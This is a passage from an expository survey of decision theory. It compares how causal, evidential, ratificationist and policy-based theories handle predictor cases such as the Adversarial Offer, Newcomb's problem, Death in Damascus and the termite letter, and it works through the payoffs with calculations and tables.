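The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75% of the time. If she can guess the buyer's choice correctly with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other box. At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a computer program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors,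 a game with much the same structure.

The buyer violates none of the causal axiom systems. His calculation requires only that his probabilities add up to one and do not vary with the act. If he dropped the second requirement and conditioned on the act, he would not buy, but he would then pay the letter-writer.

The other way to avoid the loss is to give up the single probability function. Suppose the buyer has a set of probability functions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judges each act by the function that gives it the lowest expected value. He then buys neither box. He also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuses the letter-writer, since those acts are better by $1,000 on every function in the set. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest this as one way to keep causal dominance and avoid the loss.

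Someone who judges acts by their worst case must give up Savage's sure-thing principle, P2, because an outcome that two acts share can affect his choice between them. It may offset a risk in one act and not in the other. He also turns down good bets when there is no predictor. If a stranger has hidden $3 in one of two boxes, and the chooser has no idea which, he may refuse to pay $1 for either, although the two together cost $2 and certainly contain $3.

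### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

One reply is that a causal decision maker should randomize. If the buyer tosses a coin that the seller cannot foresee and buys the box it selects, he finds money at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. By his own calculation, though, tossing the coin is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the value of the better box. He has a reason to consider it only when the boxes seem equally good, and even then he may break the tie by a predictable rule such as alphabetical order.

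Deliberation might bring him to such a tie. As he leans towards box 1, he becomes more confident that the seller foresaw this, so box 2 looks better, and vice versa. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, argues that he should end up undecided, and that some process other than a decision will then settle what he does. If the seller cannot foresee the result, the causal decision maker makes a profit and does better than the evidential decision maker, who gets nothing.

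On this view, the original calculation was wrong to use the probabilities the buyer had before deliberating. Schwarz writes in *Decision problems without equilibria* that nobody defends the version of causal theory that uses those probabilities, and suggests calling it "strawman CDT". The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied in a comment that some people do defend it in conversation. Gallow added that Armendt defends a similar theory, on which an act is permissible at a time if it has the highest expected utility by the agent's probabilities at that time, even if deliberation hasn't settled.

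Schwarz's reply depends on what the seller can foresee. If she can predict how indecision ends, an undecided buyer expects to lose $0.25 but thinks that deciding on one of the boxes would gain him $0.50, so his indecision is unstable. Schwarz is unsure what to say about such cases. Perhaps every option is forbidden, or perhaps there is no rational verdict, but he sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right.

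A seller with this ability is plausible if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and she has its source code. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who cannot predict coin tosses but empties both boxes when she sees the buyer toss a coin. Choosing a box by coin toss then causes a loss of about $1, so a causal decision maker will not do it, and the original argument applies again.

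An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when the buyer supposes he has decided on it. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts would forbid buying either box. It would also forbid declining, because a buyer who expects to decline thinks both boxes are probably full. The rule therefore leaves him no permitted option unless he can randomize unpredictably.

### Paying to avoid the offer

The Adversarial Offer produces only an expected loss, and the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend it to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of offers at different times that together guarantee a loss, even though the agent accepts each one by his own rule. Simply letting the buyer return his box for a small fee once he regrets the purchase may not work, because a buyer who knows about the refund may foresee that he will use it and so not buy in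 the first place.

They instead add a choice before the purchase. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay.

On Monday, the buyer treats his choice on Tuesday like any other uncertain event. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he values letting Tuesday's offer go ahead at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He therefore pays $0.20 to prevent the offer and loses that sum for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

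The argument assumes that the buyer knows the rules, expects to reason causally on Tuesday and cannot commit on Monday to not buying a box. He need not reason causally on Monday, since an evidential decision maker who expected to become a causal one overnight would also pay. Schwarz agrees that paying is sensible if you know that you will foolishly buy a box, but denies that causal theory, properly understood, permits the purchase.

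In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision maker might commit to one box and still take both later because the forecast is made in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing new about them before Tuesday.

In *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021), Spencer begins a related argument by proposing the Guaranteed Principle. Under this principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision in which some option is known to yield $n to one in which every option yields less than $n. The idea behind it is that extra options cannot make a rational agent worse off.

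Spencer applies it to a case called the Frustrater. An envelope contains $40, and boxes A and B contain a total of $100. If a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take A, the $100 is in B, and if the forecast was B, it is in A. If the forecast was the envelope, each box contains $50. Whatever probabilities the agent gives the three forecasts, her causal values for A and B add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. She therefore takes a box over the envelope, and the box is usually empty.

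Now suppose she can choose between a room where she receives $35 and a second room where she faces the Frustrater. If the predictor is almost perfect, a causal decision maker who knows how she makes decisions expects to leave the second room with almost nothing. If the predictor foresees her choice of box only about 80% of the time, Spencer calculates that entering the second room is worth $26. Either way, she takes the $35, although she knows that the second room contains an envelope with $40.

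Spencer thinks the agent's mistake is her disposition to take a box, not this choice of room, which protects her from a later mistake. His argument assumes that she cannot choose "enter the second room and take box A" as a single act, since she would value that act at $50 or more if she thought A at least as likely as B to hold the money. To satisfy the Guaranteed Principle, she must expect to take the envelope. The principle therefore sometimes requires her to choose an act that never has the highest causal expected utility, whatever her probabilities.

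### Paying not to know

Free information usually helps with a decision, or at worst makes no difference. In the standard proof, published in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good calculates the value of information by assuming that an informed agent will choose whatever then has the highest expected utility. But a causal decision maker may foresee that choosing this way will turn out badly.

Suppose we change the Adversarial Offer so that the seller fills the boxes on only one day in four, chosen at random, and leaves both empty on the other days. She predicts which box the buyer would take if he knew it was a day when she fills them. If he does not know, even a box that she always fills on those days is worth only 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 to him, which is less than the price, so he declines and loses nothing.

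Suppose a friend offers to tell him for free whether the seller filled the boxes today. The answer will be yes one time in four, and he will then buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. Hearing the answer is therefore worth −$0.0625 to him, so he would pay the friend 5 cents to keep quiet. An evidential decision maker would not pay, because she would decline to buy a box whatever the friend said.

Good's proof fails here because it assumes the purchase is worth the profit the buyer will expect just before making it, when he already knows that the purchase will be evidence against that profit. A causal theorist who accepts Schwarz's reply can use it again, because the buyer would profit from the purchase, and so welcome the news, if the seller could not foresee his indecision. If the seller can foresee it, a buyer who followed an axiom against paying to avoid free information would have to either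 decline to buy after hearing the news, against his causal calculation, or ignore what he knows about his future choices.

Evidential decision makers also pay to stay ignorant, like the contestant who gave up $1 to avoid learning what was in the opaque box. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow raises the price to $60 and has the contestant take the money from an orphan she is playing for.

### Ahmed's insurance cases

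Arif Ahmed's two-stage cases combine a Newcomb-like choice with a bet on whether the predictor foresaw it. In the first, Newcomb-Insurance, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Before opening the box, the agent bets on the forecast. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Weirich explains that a causal decision maker may take both boxes and bet that the forecast was right, which earns her $25. Taking one box and betting that the forecast was wrong would have earned her $75 whatever the forecast was.

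Spencer changes the amounts so that the causal decision maker loses money. The transparent box now contains $10. The opaque box contains $50 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and a $50 debt otherwise. The bets stay the same.

| First choice | Bet on the forecast | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box | Wrong | $25 | $25 |
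| Both boxes | Right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes | Wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is right about 90% of the time, so at the second stage followers of either theory bet that the forecast was right. The agent knows this at the first stage. If she thinks the two forecasts equally likely, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25 by her causal calculation, and taking both is worth −$15. She takes both and is certain to lose $15, although another pair of choices would have guaranteed her a gain of $25.

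The obvious axiom to block this would extend dominance to sequences, forbidding any series of choices that does worse in every state than another available series. It excludes the third row of the table, which is worse than the second in both columns, but also the first row, which is worse than the fourth. An evidential decision maker chooses the first row and expects 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125 = $55 from it. The axiom would therefore forbid anyone from betting on a reliable predictor at favourable odds, whatever they did at the first stage.

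Weirich gives a reason to accept dominance for single acts and reject it for sequences. An agent directly controls only the act in front of her, and controls a sequence indirectly, by choosing its acts one at a time. If each act is rational, so is the sequence. Spencer reaches a similar verdict by treating the agent's earlier and later selves as two players, who in this case face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does what is best from its own point of view, and the result is worse for both. The same defence does not work for the two rooms, because there both selves value the $35 less than any plan that includes entering the second room.

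In Ahmed's other case, Psycho-Insurance, an agent can press a button. Pressing costs her $1 if the predictor forecast that she would press, and gains her $1 if not. She can then bet that the forecast was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and bets, she loses $0.50 whatever the forecast was. If she expects to bet, pressing still has a higher causal value than not pressing whenever she thinks it more than 50% likely that the predictor forecast a press.

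Whether she reaches that point depends on how she deliberates. Schwarz argues in *A dutch book against CDT?* that her confidence in that forecast should fall as she becomes less inclined to press. Her deliberation can settle on pressing (worth −$0.50), not pressing ($0.50) or indecision ($0). Schwarz thinks a sensible causal theory selects the best of these, so she does not press and wins the bet. A theory that accepts any stable result may allow the sure loss. Even this is uncertain, because an agent who is sure the predictor forecast pressing might reason that if she did not press, she would not bet on the forecast either. Not pressing would then be worth $0, which is better than losing $0.50.

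### An agent who cannot bind herself

An agent who could fix her later choices in advance would avoid many of these losses. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that such losses are therefore no objection to a decision theory. They wrote that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind" (quoted in Meacham 2009, *Binding and Its Consequences*).

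Their example has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any single piece doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many, so she is always better off accepting the next one. She takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would take some finite number and stop.

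Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and that her success there does not excuse a bad result in the original one. The bad result would be excusable if no rule could do better without binding, but some rules can, such as choosing at each point the act one would have wanted to bind oneself to at the start.

Binding would also do little to help the buyer of the boxes. If he could bind himself on Monday, he would do so after the seller had filled them, and by his causal calculation the best plan would be to buy one. He would exchange a certain loss of $0.20 for an expected loss of $0.25. The power to bind can even be harmful in a version of Newcomb-Insurance from Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, where the agent may also toss a coin. A causal decision maker who makes her two choices separately can take one box, bet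 on a correct forecast and get $125. If she has to choose a whole plan at once, her only stable choice is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, for an average of $75.

Gallow's switching case is harder for causal theorists because settling the first choice does not help. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. An infallible predictor has left nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the one after it and a bill for $100 in the one before it. Suppose she takes A, and let x be her probability that she will keep it. Keeping A is worth 100x − 100 dollars, and switching to B is worth 100x − 60 dollars after the fee. Switching is worth more whatever x is, so she pays $60 for an empty box that she could have taken for free at the start.

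Gallow calls this an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons, in which one person's successive selves each act rationally and together bring about a result that is bad for all of them. Schwarz replies that such tragedies cannot arise among agents who all care only about the same total, as these selves do. He attributes the result instead to the predictor, who gives worse boxes to people who will switch. Dominance for sequences would forbid the switch, because taking B at the start is $60 better than switching to it later, whatever the forecast was. But once she has A, switching to B gains her $40 after the fee under either forecast, so to refuse she would have to give up causal dominance for the choice in front of her.

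Another possible axiom would require the agent to follow, at each stage, the plan she would have chosen at the start. This blocks the $0.20 fee, since never paying and never buying is better than paying. It does not block the purchase on Tuesday, which loses money even when there is no earlier choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the axiom also makes irrelevant choices matter. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with no earlier choice takes both boxes. But if she has to decide whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor examines her, she takes only one box, because that is the plan she would have chosen that day.

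### Betting on the gap between the two theories

Apart from Satan's apple, these cases all need a predictor. The AI researcher Abram Demski has devised a bet that works in any problem, provided only that the agent's causal and evidential values for some act differ. The bookmaker sells the agent a contract on that act before she decides, then offers to buy it back for less while she is deciding.

For example, suppose a contestant in Newcomb's problem thinks she is 50% likely to take one box and the opaque box is 50% likely to be full. Her causal value for taking one box is $500,000, and her evidential value is $990,000. The contract is void if she takes both boxes. If she takes one, it pays her a thousandth of the amount by which her winnings exceed $500,000, or charges her a thousandth of any shortfall.

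Before deciding, she values the contract as she would any bet, by her conditional probabilities. It is worth 0.5 × $490,000 / 1,000 = $245 to her, so she buys it for $2. As she decides, the bookmaker offers her $1 for it. If she is considering both boxes, the contract will be void. If she is considering one box, her causal estimate of her winnings is $500,000, so she expects the contract to pay nothing. In either case she sells it and loses $1. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that she doesn't, including which act she will choose.

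The argument assumes that buying the contract does not affect what the contestant later does, which is why the stakes are small. More importantly, it assumes that she gives some probability to taking one box. A causal decision maker who is certain that she will take both boxes values the contract at nothing and does not buy it. Demski replies that real agents are seldom certain of their own choices and that a decision theory should also advise people who do not always follow it. The argument also depends on why she is uncertain. If only a random slip would make her take one box, she can sell the contract when she takes both boxes and keep it when she slips, which is when it pays, so she has no guaranteed loss.

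Demski concludes only that the two values should agree for any act the agent might actually do, not that causal theory is false. As an axiom, this would require that supposing an act give the same probabilities as conditioning on it whenever the act has positive probability. A contestant who was at all unsure what she would do would then have to value one box at $990,000 and take it, and an unsure homeowner would pay the letter-writer. Spohn's ban on probabilities for one's own acts would also stop the contestant from buying the contract, since she could not put a price on it. But she could not then say how likely she was to take one box, even the week before.

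## Ratifiability and rules that depend on the menu

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer regrets his purchase as soon as he pays, because he can then infer that his box is probably empty. He could have worked this out beforehand. Several theorists therefore keep the causal view of what an act achieves, but require that a choice still look right when the agent supposes he has made it.

### Advice that shifts with the choice

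Gibbard and Harper discussed a case in 1978 called Death in Damascus, in which a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has predicted which city the man will be in, is never wrong, and will be waiting there. Yudkowsky and Soares add a cost of $1,000 for fleeing to Aleppo. Suppose the man values his life at $1,000,000, and let d be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. By the causal calculation, staying is worth (1 − d) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth d × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

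| Probability that Death is in Damascus | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $700,000 | $299,000 |
| 50.05% | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 70% | $300,000 | $699,000 |

Because Death is never wrong, d is also the man's probability that he will stay. The more likely he thinks he is to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa.

The two acts in Damascus are about equally bad, so the choice between them may not matter much. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases where the choice seems to matter a great deal. In the best known, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like them dead, unless she is one herself, and she is almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, values pressing at −90 if she is a psychopath and 10 if she is not, and not pressing at 0. If p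 is her probability of being a psychopath, the expected value of pressing is 10 − 100p.

If she starts at p = 5%, pressing is worth 5, so causal theory favours it. Once she has decided to press, p is close to 100% and pressing is worth about −90. If she decides against pressing, p falls to nearly zero and pressing is worth about 10. Egan and Wedgwood find it obvious that she should not press. Evidential theory also implies this, since pressing is strong evidence of a terrible outcome, but Wedgwood rejects that theory because of Newcomb's problem.

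Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem does not refute causal theory, Egan's cases do not either.

### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, hoping to get causal verdicts without causal concepts. A ratifiable decision, in his informal account, is one to perform an act that looks best by the probabilities the agent thinks she would have if she finally decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let each K be a state that the agent cannot influence. An act A is ratifiable if and only if, for every available act B,

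Σ P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)] ≥ 0.

The definition uses probabilities conditional on A, as Jeffrey does, but applies the same probabilities to the rival act B, as Savage does. Savage's system cannot express the definition because it has no probabilities of states given acts. Jeffrey's can express it only if someone first identifies the states that acts do not influence, which requires the causal judgements he hoped to avoid.

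In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, since it is $1,000 better in each state. For the same reason, refusing is the only ratifiable response to the letter about termites. The other proposals in this section also compare acts state by state and agree about both cases. The Adversarial Offer is harder, because neither buying a box nor declining is ratifiable.

Skyrms proves that an act has the highest causal value at the moment an agent becomes certain of doing it, provided that the act remains ratifiable up to that moment and her conditional probabilities change continuously. This is because once she is certain of the act, supposing that she does it doesn't change her probabilities.

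An agent who chooses a ratifiable act can still end up with a poor result. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, a demon that never errs pays $1 for act 1 if it forecast act 1, and $2 for act 2 if it forecast act 2. Both acts are ratifiable. An agent who has become sure she will choose act 1 is also sure that act 2 would pay nothing, so she is content with $1 when she could have had $2.

A ratificationist therefore needs a way to choose among ratifiable acts. One rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest value given that she chooses it, which here is act 2. Now suppose there is a third act, which pays $3 if the demon forecast act 2 and nothing otherwise, and that acts 1 and 2 each pay $1 if the demon forecast act 3. Act 3 is not ratifiable, since anyone who settles on it would do better with either of the others. Act 2 is no longer ratifiable, because if she settles on it, act 3 would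 be better. The rule now selects act 1. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option nobody should choose must not change which of the original options is best.

Skyrms also proves that if an agent knows she will maximize expected utility when she acts, and knows how she will break ties, she must already be certain that her act will be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, she is then certain that she will take both boxes, so the evidential value of taking only one is undefined and the two theories cannot conflict. In Death in Damascus, no act is ratifiable, so nobody facing that choice can have this self-knowledge. The game theorist Robert Aumann used the same reasoning, without the term "ratifiable", to argue that players will be in a form of equilibrium if their rationality is common knowledge among them.

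### When the only ratifiable act is the worst

Requiring ratifiability can lead to a plainly bad choice. Skyrms published a counterexample in 1984, and Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* describes a simple case. An agent may open a black box, a white box or neither, and a reliable predictor has filled the boxes as follows.

| Forecast | In the black box | In the white box | For opening neither |
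|---|---|---|---|
| Opens black | $2 | $1,000,000 | 1 cent |
| Opens white | $1,000 | $1 | 1 cent |
| Opens neither | Nothing | Nothing | 1 cent |

If she supposes that she opens one box, the other looks far better. If she supposes that she opens neither, both are empty and the cent is the best she can get. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable act, even though she could expect at least a dollar from opening either box.

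Changing two payoffs turns this case into exploitation by a predictor. Suppose that opening neither box means paying the predictor one cent, and that she puts a $1 invoice in each box whenever she predicts that the agent will open neither. Opening neither is now the only ratifiable act, so she collects a cent from every strict ratificationist and never has to put money in a box.

Schwarz replies that agents choose decisions rather than physical acts, and that if deciding is an option, so is remaining undecided. Suppose the agent is undecided between the two boxes, with about a 0.1% chance of opening the black one, and gives the same probability to the predictor having forecast black. Each box is then worth about $999 to her. This state is ratifiable and much better than the cent, so the rule of taking the best ratifiable option selects it. But she can expect to receive $999 only if the predictor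 cannot foresee how her indecision will end. If the predictor can foresee it, she gets a dollar or two.

The philosopher William Harper similarly proposed adding ratifiability and game theory's mixed strategies (choosing an act at random) to causal decision theory, as Weirich explains in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986). Both proposals work only if the extra options are available without a large penalty. Skyrms points out that randomizing may carry a heavy penalty, or that a demon may predict its result, and Schwarz asks what the agent should do if someone severely punishes indecision. For problems with no ratifiable act, Skyrms suggests that an agent who foresees this may as well ignore ratifiability and do whatever currently has the highest expected utility. The buyer would then go back to buying one of the seller's boxes.

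### Deliberating to equilibrium

Skyrms preferred to describe how an agent's beliefs should change while she deliberates. She calculates the causal value of each act from her current probabilities and becomes slightly more confident that she will do whichever act looks better. This changes her probabilities for the states, so she calculates again. The process ends at an equilibrium, where every act to which she gives positive probability has the same causal value and no other act has a higher one. The man in Damascus ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay. The agent with the button ends up 10% confident that she will press it, since at p = 10% pressing has a causal value of zero, the same as not pressing.

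Frank Arntzenius defended a version of this view in 2008, arguing that a rational agent should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Joyce (2012) applies it to Egan's cases. In one, shooting someone is worth −30 to an agent who has a certain brain lesion and 10 to one who does not, and refraining is worth 0. Shooting and refraining have the same expected value when the probability of the lesion is 25%. Joyce thinks an agent should not act until she has taken into account what she learns from deliberating. At equilibrium she is indifferent and may do either.

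Many readers will find this too permissive, because it allows the agent to press the button. Schwarz thinks the right end point is indecision itself, since by the time she could decide to press, not pressing would look much better. He accepts that the theory no longer singles out an act in either version, but thinks the alternative is worse. If only the black and white boxes are available, an evidential decision maker opens the black one for $2 while knowing that the white one contains a million dollars. This seems to him just as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

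Yudkowsky and Soares object with a case in which the man in Damascus, once he has reached equilibrium, can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Letting the coin choose his city would give him an even chance of surviving. But he calculates that each city is already worth $499,500, so a random choice between them is worth the same, less the dollar. He turns down the coin and dies. A causal theorist can answer that the man's indecision might be as hard to predict as the coin, in which case he has lost nothing by refusing. The theorist can't give this answer if Death foresees how the indecision ends, as the original story seems to require.

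In the Adversarial Offer, deliberation leaves the buyer undecided between the two boxes, and he profits only if the seller cannot predict which one he will finally choose.

Schwarz also finds it unclear why learning that an act has the higher value should make an agent only slightly more confident of doing it. The result of the process can also depend on how confident she is of each act at the start. Someone who begins nearly certain that she will open neither box becomes fully certain of it and takes the cent, or pays it if the cent is a charge owed to the predictor.

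### Comparing acts within each state

Wedgwood's alternative takes its name from a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf answers that people can decide only what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood reads "time" as the state outside the agent's control. All that matters to a decision is how the available acts compare within that state, not whether the state is pleasant.

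But he agrees with evidential theorists that the probabilities should be conditional on the choice. He supports this with an analogy to belief. Someone's evidence may make "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" very probable, but they should not believe it, because it would be false if they did.

For a choice between two acts, Wedgwood takes the average of their utilities in each state as a benchmark b(K), and scores each act by

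Σ P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − b(K)].

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores $500 and taking one scores −$500. Similarly, refusing to pay the letter-writer scores $500 and paying scores −$500. With the button, pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores −5, so the agent does not press.

Gallow reaches a similar rule in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* by distinguishing two kinds of news that an act can give. It can indicate that the world is good, and it can indicate that the act is well placed to improve the world. Gallow thinks that only the second kind is a reason to act. For two acts, the relevant quantity is how much the agent expects A to improve on B, given that she chooses A:

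Σ P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)].

This is twice Wedgwood's score, so the two rules agree when there are two options. Both amount to the ordinary causal calculation with P(K) replaced by the average of P(K | A) and P(K | B). The agent reasons like a causal decision maker who thinks she is equally likely to do either act. The recommended act then stays the same as she makes up her mind, provided that the conditional probabilities don't change. In Damascus, she stays and saves the $1,000.

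The rule does not protect the buyer from the seller. If he buys box 1, he expects to do $0.25 worse than if he had declined (0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25). If he declines, both boxes are probably full, and he expects to do at least $1.25 worse than if he had bought one. Buying has the smaller expected shortfall, so it wins each comparison with declining, and he loses $0.25 on average.

With more than two options, Wedgwood has to decide which acts count towards the benchmark. He illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two boxes:

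- If the predictor forecast Left, there is $100 in Left and $120 in Right.
- If she forecast Right, there is $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right.

The two-option rule favours Left, which scores −10 against −250 for Right. But people also have insane options, such as giving all their money to a politician they despise, and including enough of these lowers the benchmark so far that Right scores higher. Wedgwood therefore suggests setting the benchmark by averaging only the acts that remain after excluding those the agent is virtually certain never to choose and those that another act dominates.

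This makes no difference to the buyer, who still buys a box. It also gives a bad result for Schwarz's black and white boxes. With a perfect predictor, opening the black box scores about −$333,332, opening the white one about −$333, and opening neither two-thirds of a cent, so an agent following the rule opens neither and takes the cent.

The buyer would decline if the benchmark were instead the best available result in each state, so that the score measured expected regret. Declining always falls $2 short of buying a full box, while buying falls $3 short 75% of the time, an average of $2.25. But opening neither the black box nor the white one involves no regret, so an agent who minimizes regret still takes the cent. Wedgwood rejects this benchmark for a different reason, which is that it gives an act no credit for how much better it does than its rivals.

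He openly gives up the independence of irrelevant alternatives and constructs a case to show why his approach must do so. Three boxes contain the following sums.

| Box | Contents in state 1 | Contents in state 2 | Probability of state 2 if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $900 | 90% |
| B | $2,000 | $0 | 90% |
| C | $0 | $1,800 | 10% |

In two-way choices, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When all three are available, C is never worse than A and sometimes better, so Wedgwood's rule drops A as dominated and then selects B. Removing C, which the agent was not going to choose, restores A as an option and changes the rule's selection from B to A.

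Wedgwood replies that a choice between two boxes is a different situation from a choice among three, and that an agent is only ever in one of them. He accepts a weaker principle, that someone who considers only some of the options in a given situation should rank them as she would after considering them all. He has no representation theorem for his approach, so it is unclear which preferences would commit an agent to it.

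### The Single Choice Principle

Brian Weatherson starts from an axiom instead. In *Four Problems in Decision Theory* and *Game Theory as Decision Theory*, he defends the Single Choice Principle, which concerns problems where the agent makes only one real choice. If she can rationally judge in advance that she should do X on reaching that choice, then doing X must be rational when she reaches it, and vice versa. The idea is that "what should I do if this turns out to be true?" and "this is true, so what should I do?" are the same question. Weatherson argues that the principle, with further assumptions, leads to a causal form of ratificationism.

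For example, a demon that never errs forecasts whether an agent would choose A or B if an alarm rang. The alarm then rings with a probability that depends on the forecast. If it doesn't ring, the agent has nothing to choose and gets nothing.

| What happens | A pays | B pays | Probability given A | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rings, A forecast | $1 | $0 | 90% | 0% |
| Alarm rings, B forecast | $0 | $2 | 0% | 10% |
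| No alarm | Nothing | Nothing | 10% | 90% |

Before the alarm rings, an evidential decision maker values A at 90 cents and B at 20 cents. After it rings, she values A at $1 and B at $2, so she switches to B. An agent who follows Wedgwood's and Gallow's rule also switches, from favouring A by 35 cents to favouring B by 50 cents. But both acts are ratifiable before and after the alarm.

Hearing the alarm cannot change whether A is ratifiable. That depends only on probabilities conditional on A, and the alarm multiplies the relevant ones by the same factor, which cannot change whether their sum is positive. The other rules combine probabilities conditional on different acts, which the alarm multiplies by different factors.

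The letter about termites has the same effect on an evidential decision maker. If the predictor never errs and the probability of termites is 1%, then before any letter comes, planning to pay is worth −$10,990 and planning to refuse is worth −$10,000. She therefore plans to refuse, but pays when the letter arrives. *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) answers the argument that one-boxers end up richer with another dynamic case, in which evidential decision makers predictably do worse than causal ones.

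The principle alone does not establish ratificationism, because a causal decision maker who uses whatever probabilities she starts with also gives the same answer before and after the alarm. Skyrms's lemma suggests one way to complete the argument, since an agent who knows that she will maximize expected utility, and how she will do so, must expect to choose a ratifiable act.

The axiom also has a drawback. A rule that obeys it cannot choose between A and B by picking the ratifiable act with the highest value given that she chooses it, because that would again mean switching from A to B. The natural response is to permit both acts. But they are not equally good, because B would still be ratifiable if A paid ten cents more. Weatherson accepts that a theory of rational choice will often be incomplete in this sense. In the Adversarial Offer, his kind of ratificationism permits nothing unless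 the buyer can randomize in a way the seller cannot foresee.

Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* looks at the same conflict from the other side. The principle in the title is a causal relative of Savage's P2. Suppose an event is causally independent of the choice, and A and B are equally rational if the event does not occur. Then A must be at least as rational as B overall if and only if A is at least as rational as B given that the event occurs. The alarm is such an event, and the averaging rule violates the principle by switching. Ordinary causal theory satisfies the principle, but its advice changes as the agent makes up her mind.

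A causal decision maker facing Newcomb's problem would like to commit to one box before the forecast, but takes both afterwards. Weatherson's axiom allows this if the advance judgement is only about what to do in front of the boxes and has no effect on the predictor. A commitment that causes the predictor to fill the box is a separate choice. Schwarz describes cases where some forms of causal decision theory violate a related principle, that it must be rational to carry out any plan it was rational to choose.

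Unlike a Dutch book, breaking the Single Choice Principle does not in itself guarantee a loss. Someone who chooses whole plans can also deny that the two questions are the same, because the earlier one is about a gamble that includes the chance of silence and the later one is about only the part that remains. In the alarm case, agents who always choose A average 90 cents, while those who choose B once they hear the alarm average 20 cents.

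## Choosing policies instead of acts

An evidential decision maker who foresees the letter about termites plans to throw it away, but pays when it comes. One way to remove this conflict is to have her follow the plan. A policy assigns an act to each observation an agent might make. Some theorists hold that she should find the policy that is best as judged from before the evidence arrives, and then do what it prescribes for the evidence she gets. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a version of this idea in 1994. Much of the later work comes from people interested in artificial agents, whose programs a predictor may be able to read.

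### Before the letter comes

Suppose the predictor never errs and the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that her house has termites. Before any letter arrives, her two policies have these results.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | Letter comes, −$1,000 | No letter, −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | No letter, $0 | Letter comes, −$1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

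Refusing is better by $990, the $1,000 payment multiplied by the 99% chance of having to make it. Refusing is better at any probability of termites t below one, not just 1%, and the advantage is (1 − t) × $1,000. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the advantage falls to about $980.

These are evidential calculations, and they favour refusing because the owner's policy is evidence about termites only once she conditions on having received a letter.

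In Newcomb's problem, the contestant observes nothing relevant before choosing, so her policies are just the two acts, and taking one box is still better. The forecast affects the contestant's prize but not the owner's termites. An agent who chooses policies can therefore combine one-boxing with refusal, which no rule that considers only the situation after the letter arrives can do.

She also declines the Adversarial Offer, because a policy of buying either box loses $0.25 on average. She therefore has no reason to pay $0.20 to avoid the offer. Her protection against ordinary blackmail is less complete. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will cost the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000, and who starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. If he wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average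 and a policy of paying costs $1,000. She therefore refuses, even when he has started the program by mistake and refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If his error rate is above 0.1%, paying is the better policy, so he can collect from her even though a perfect predictor could not.

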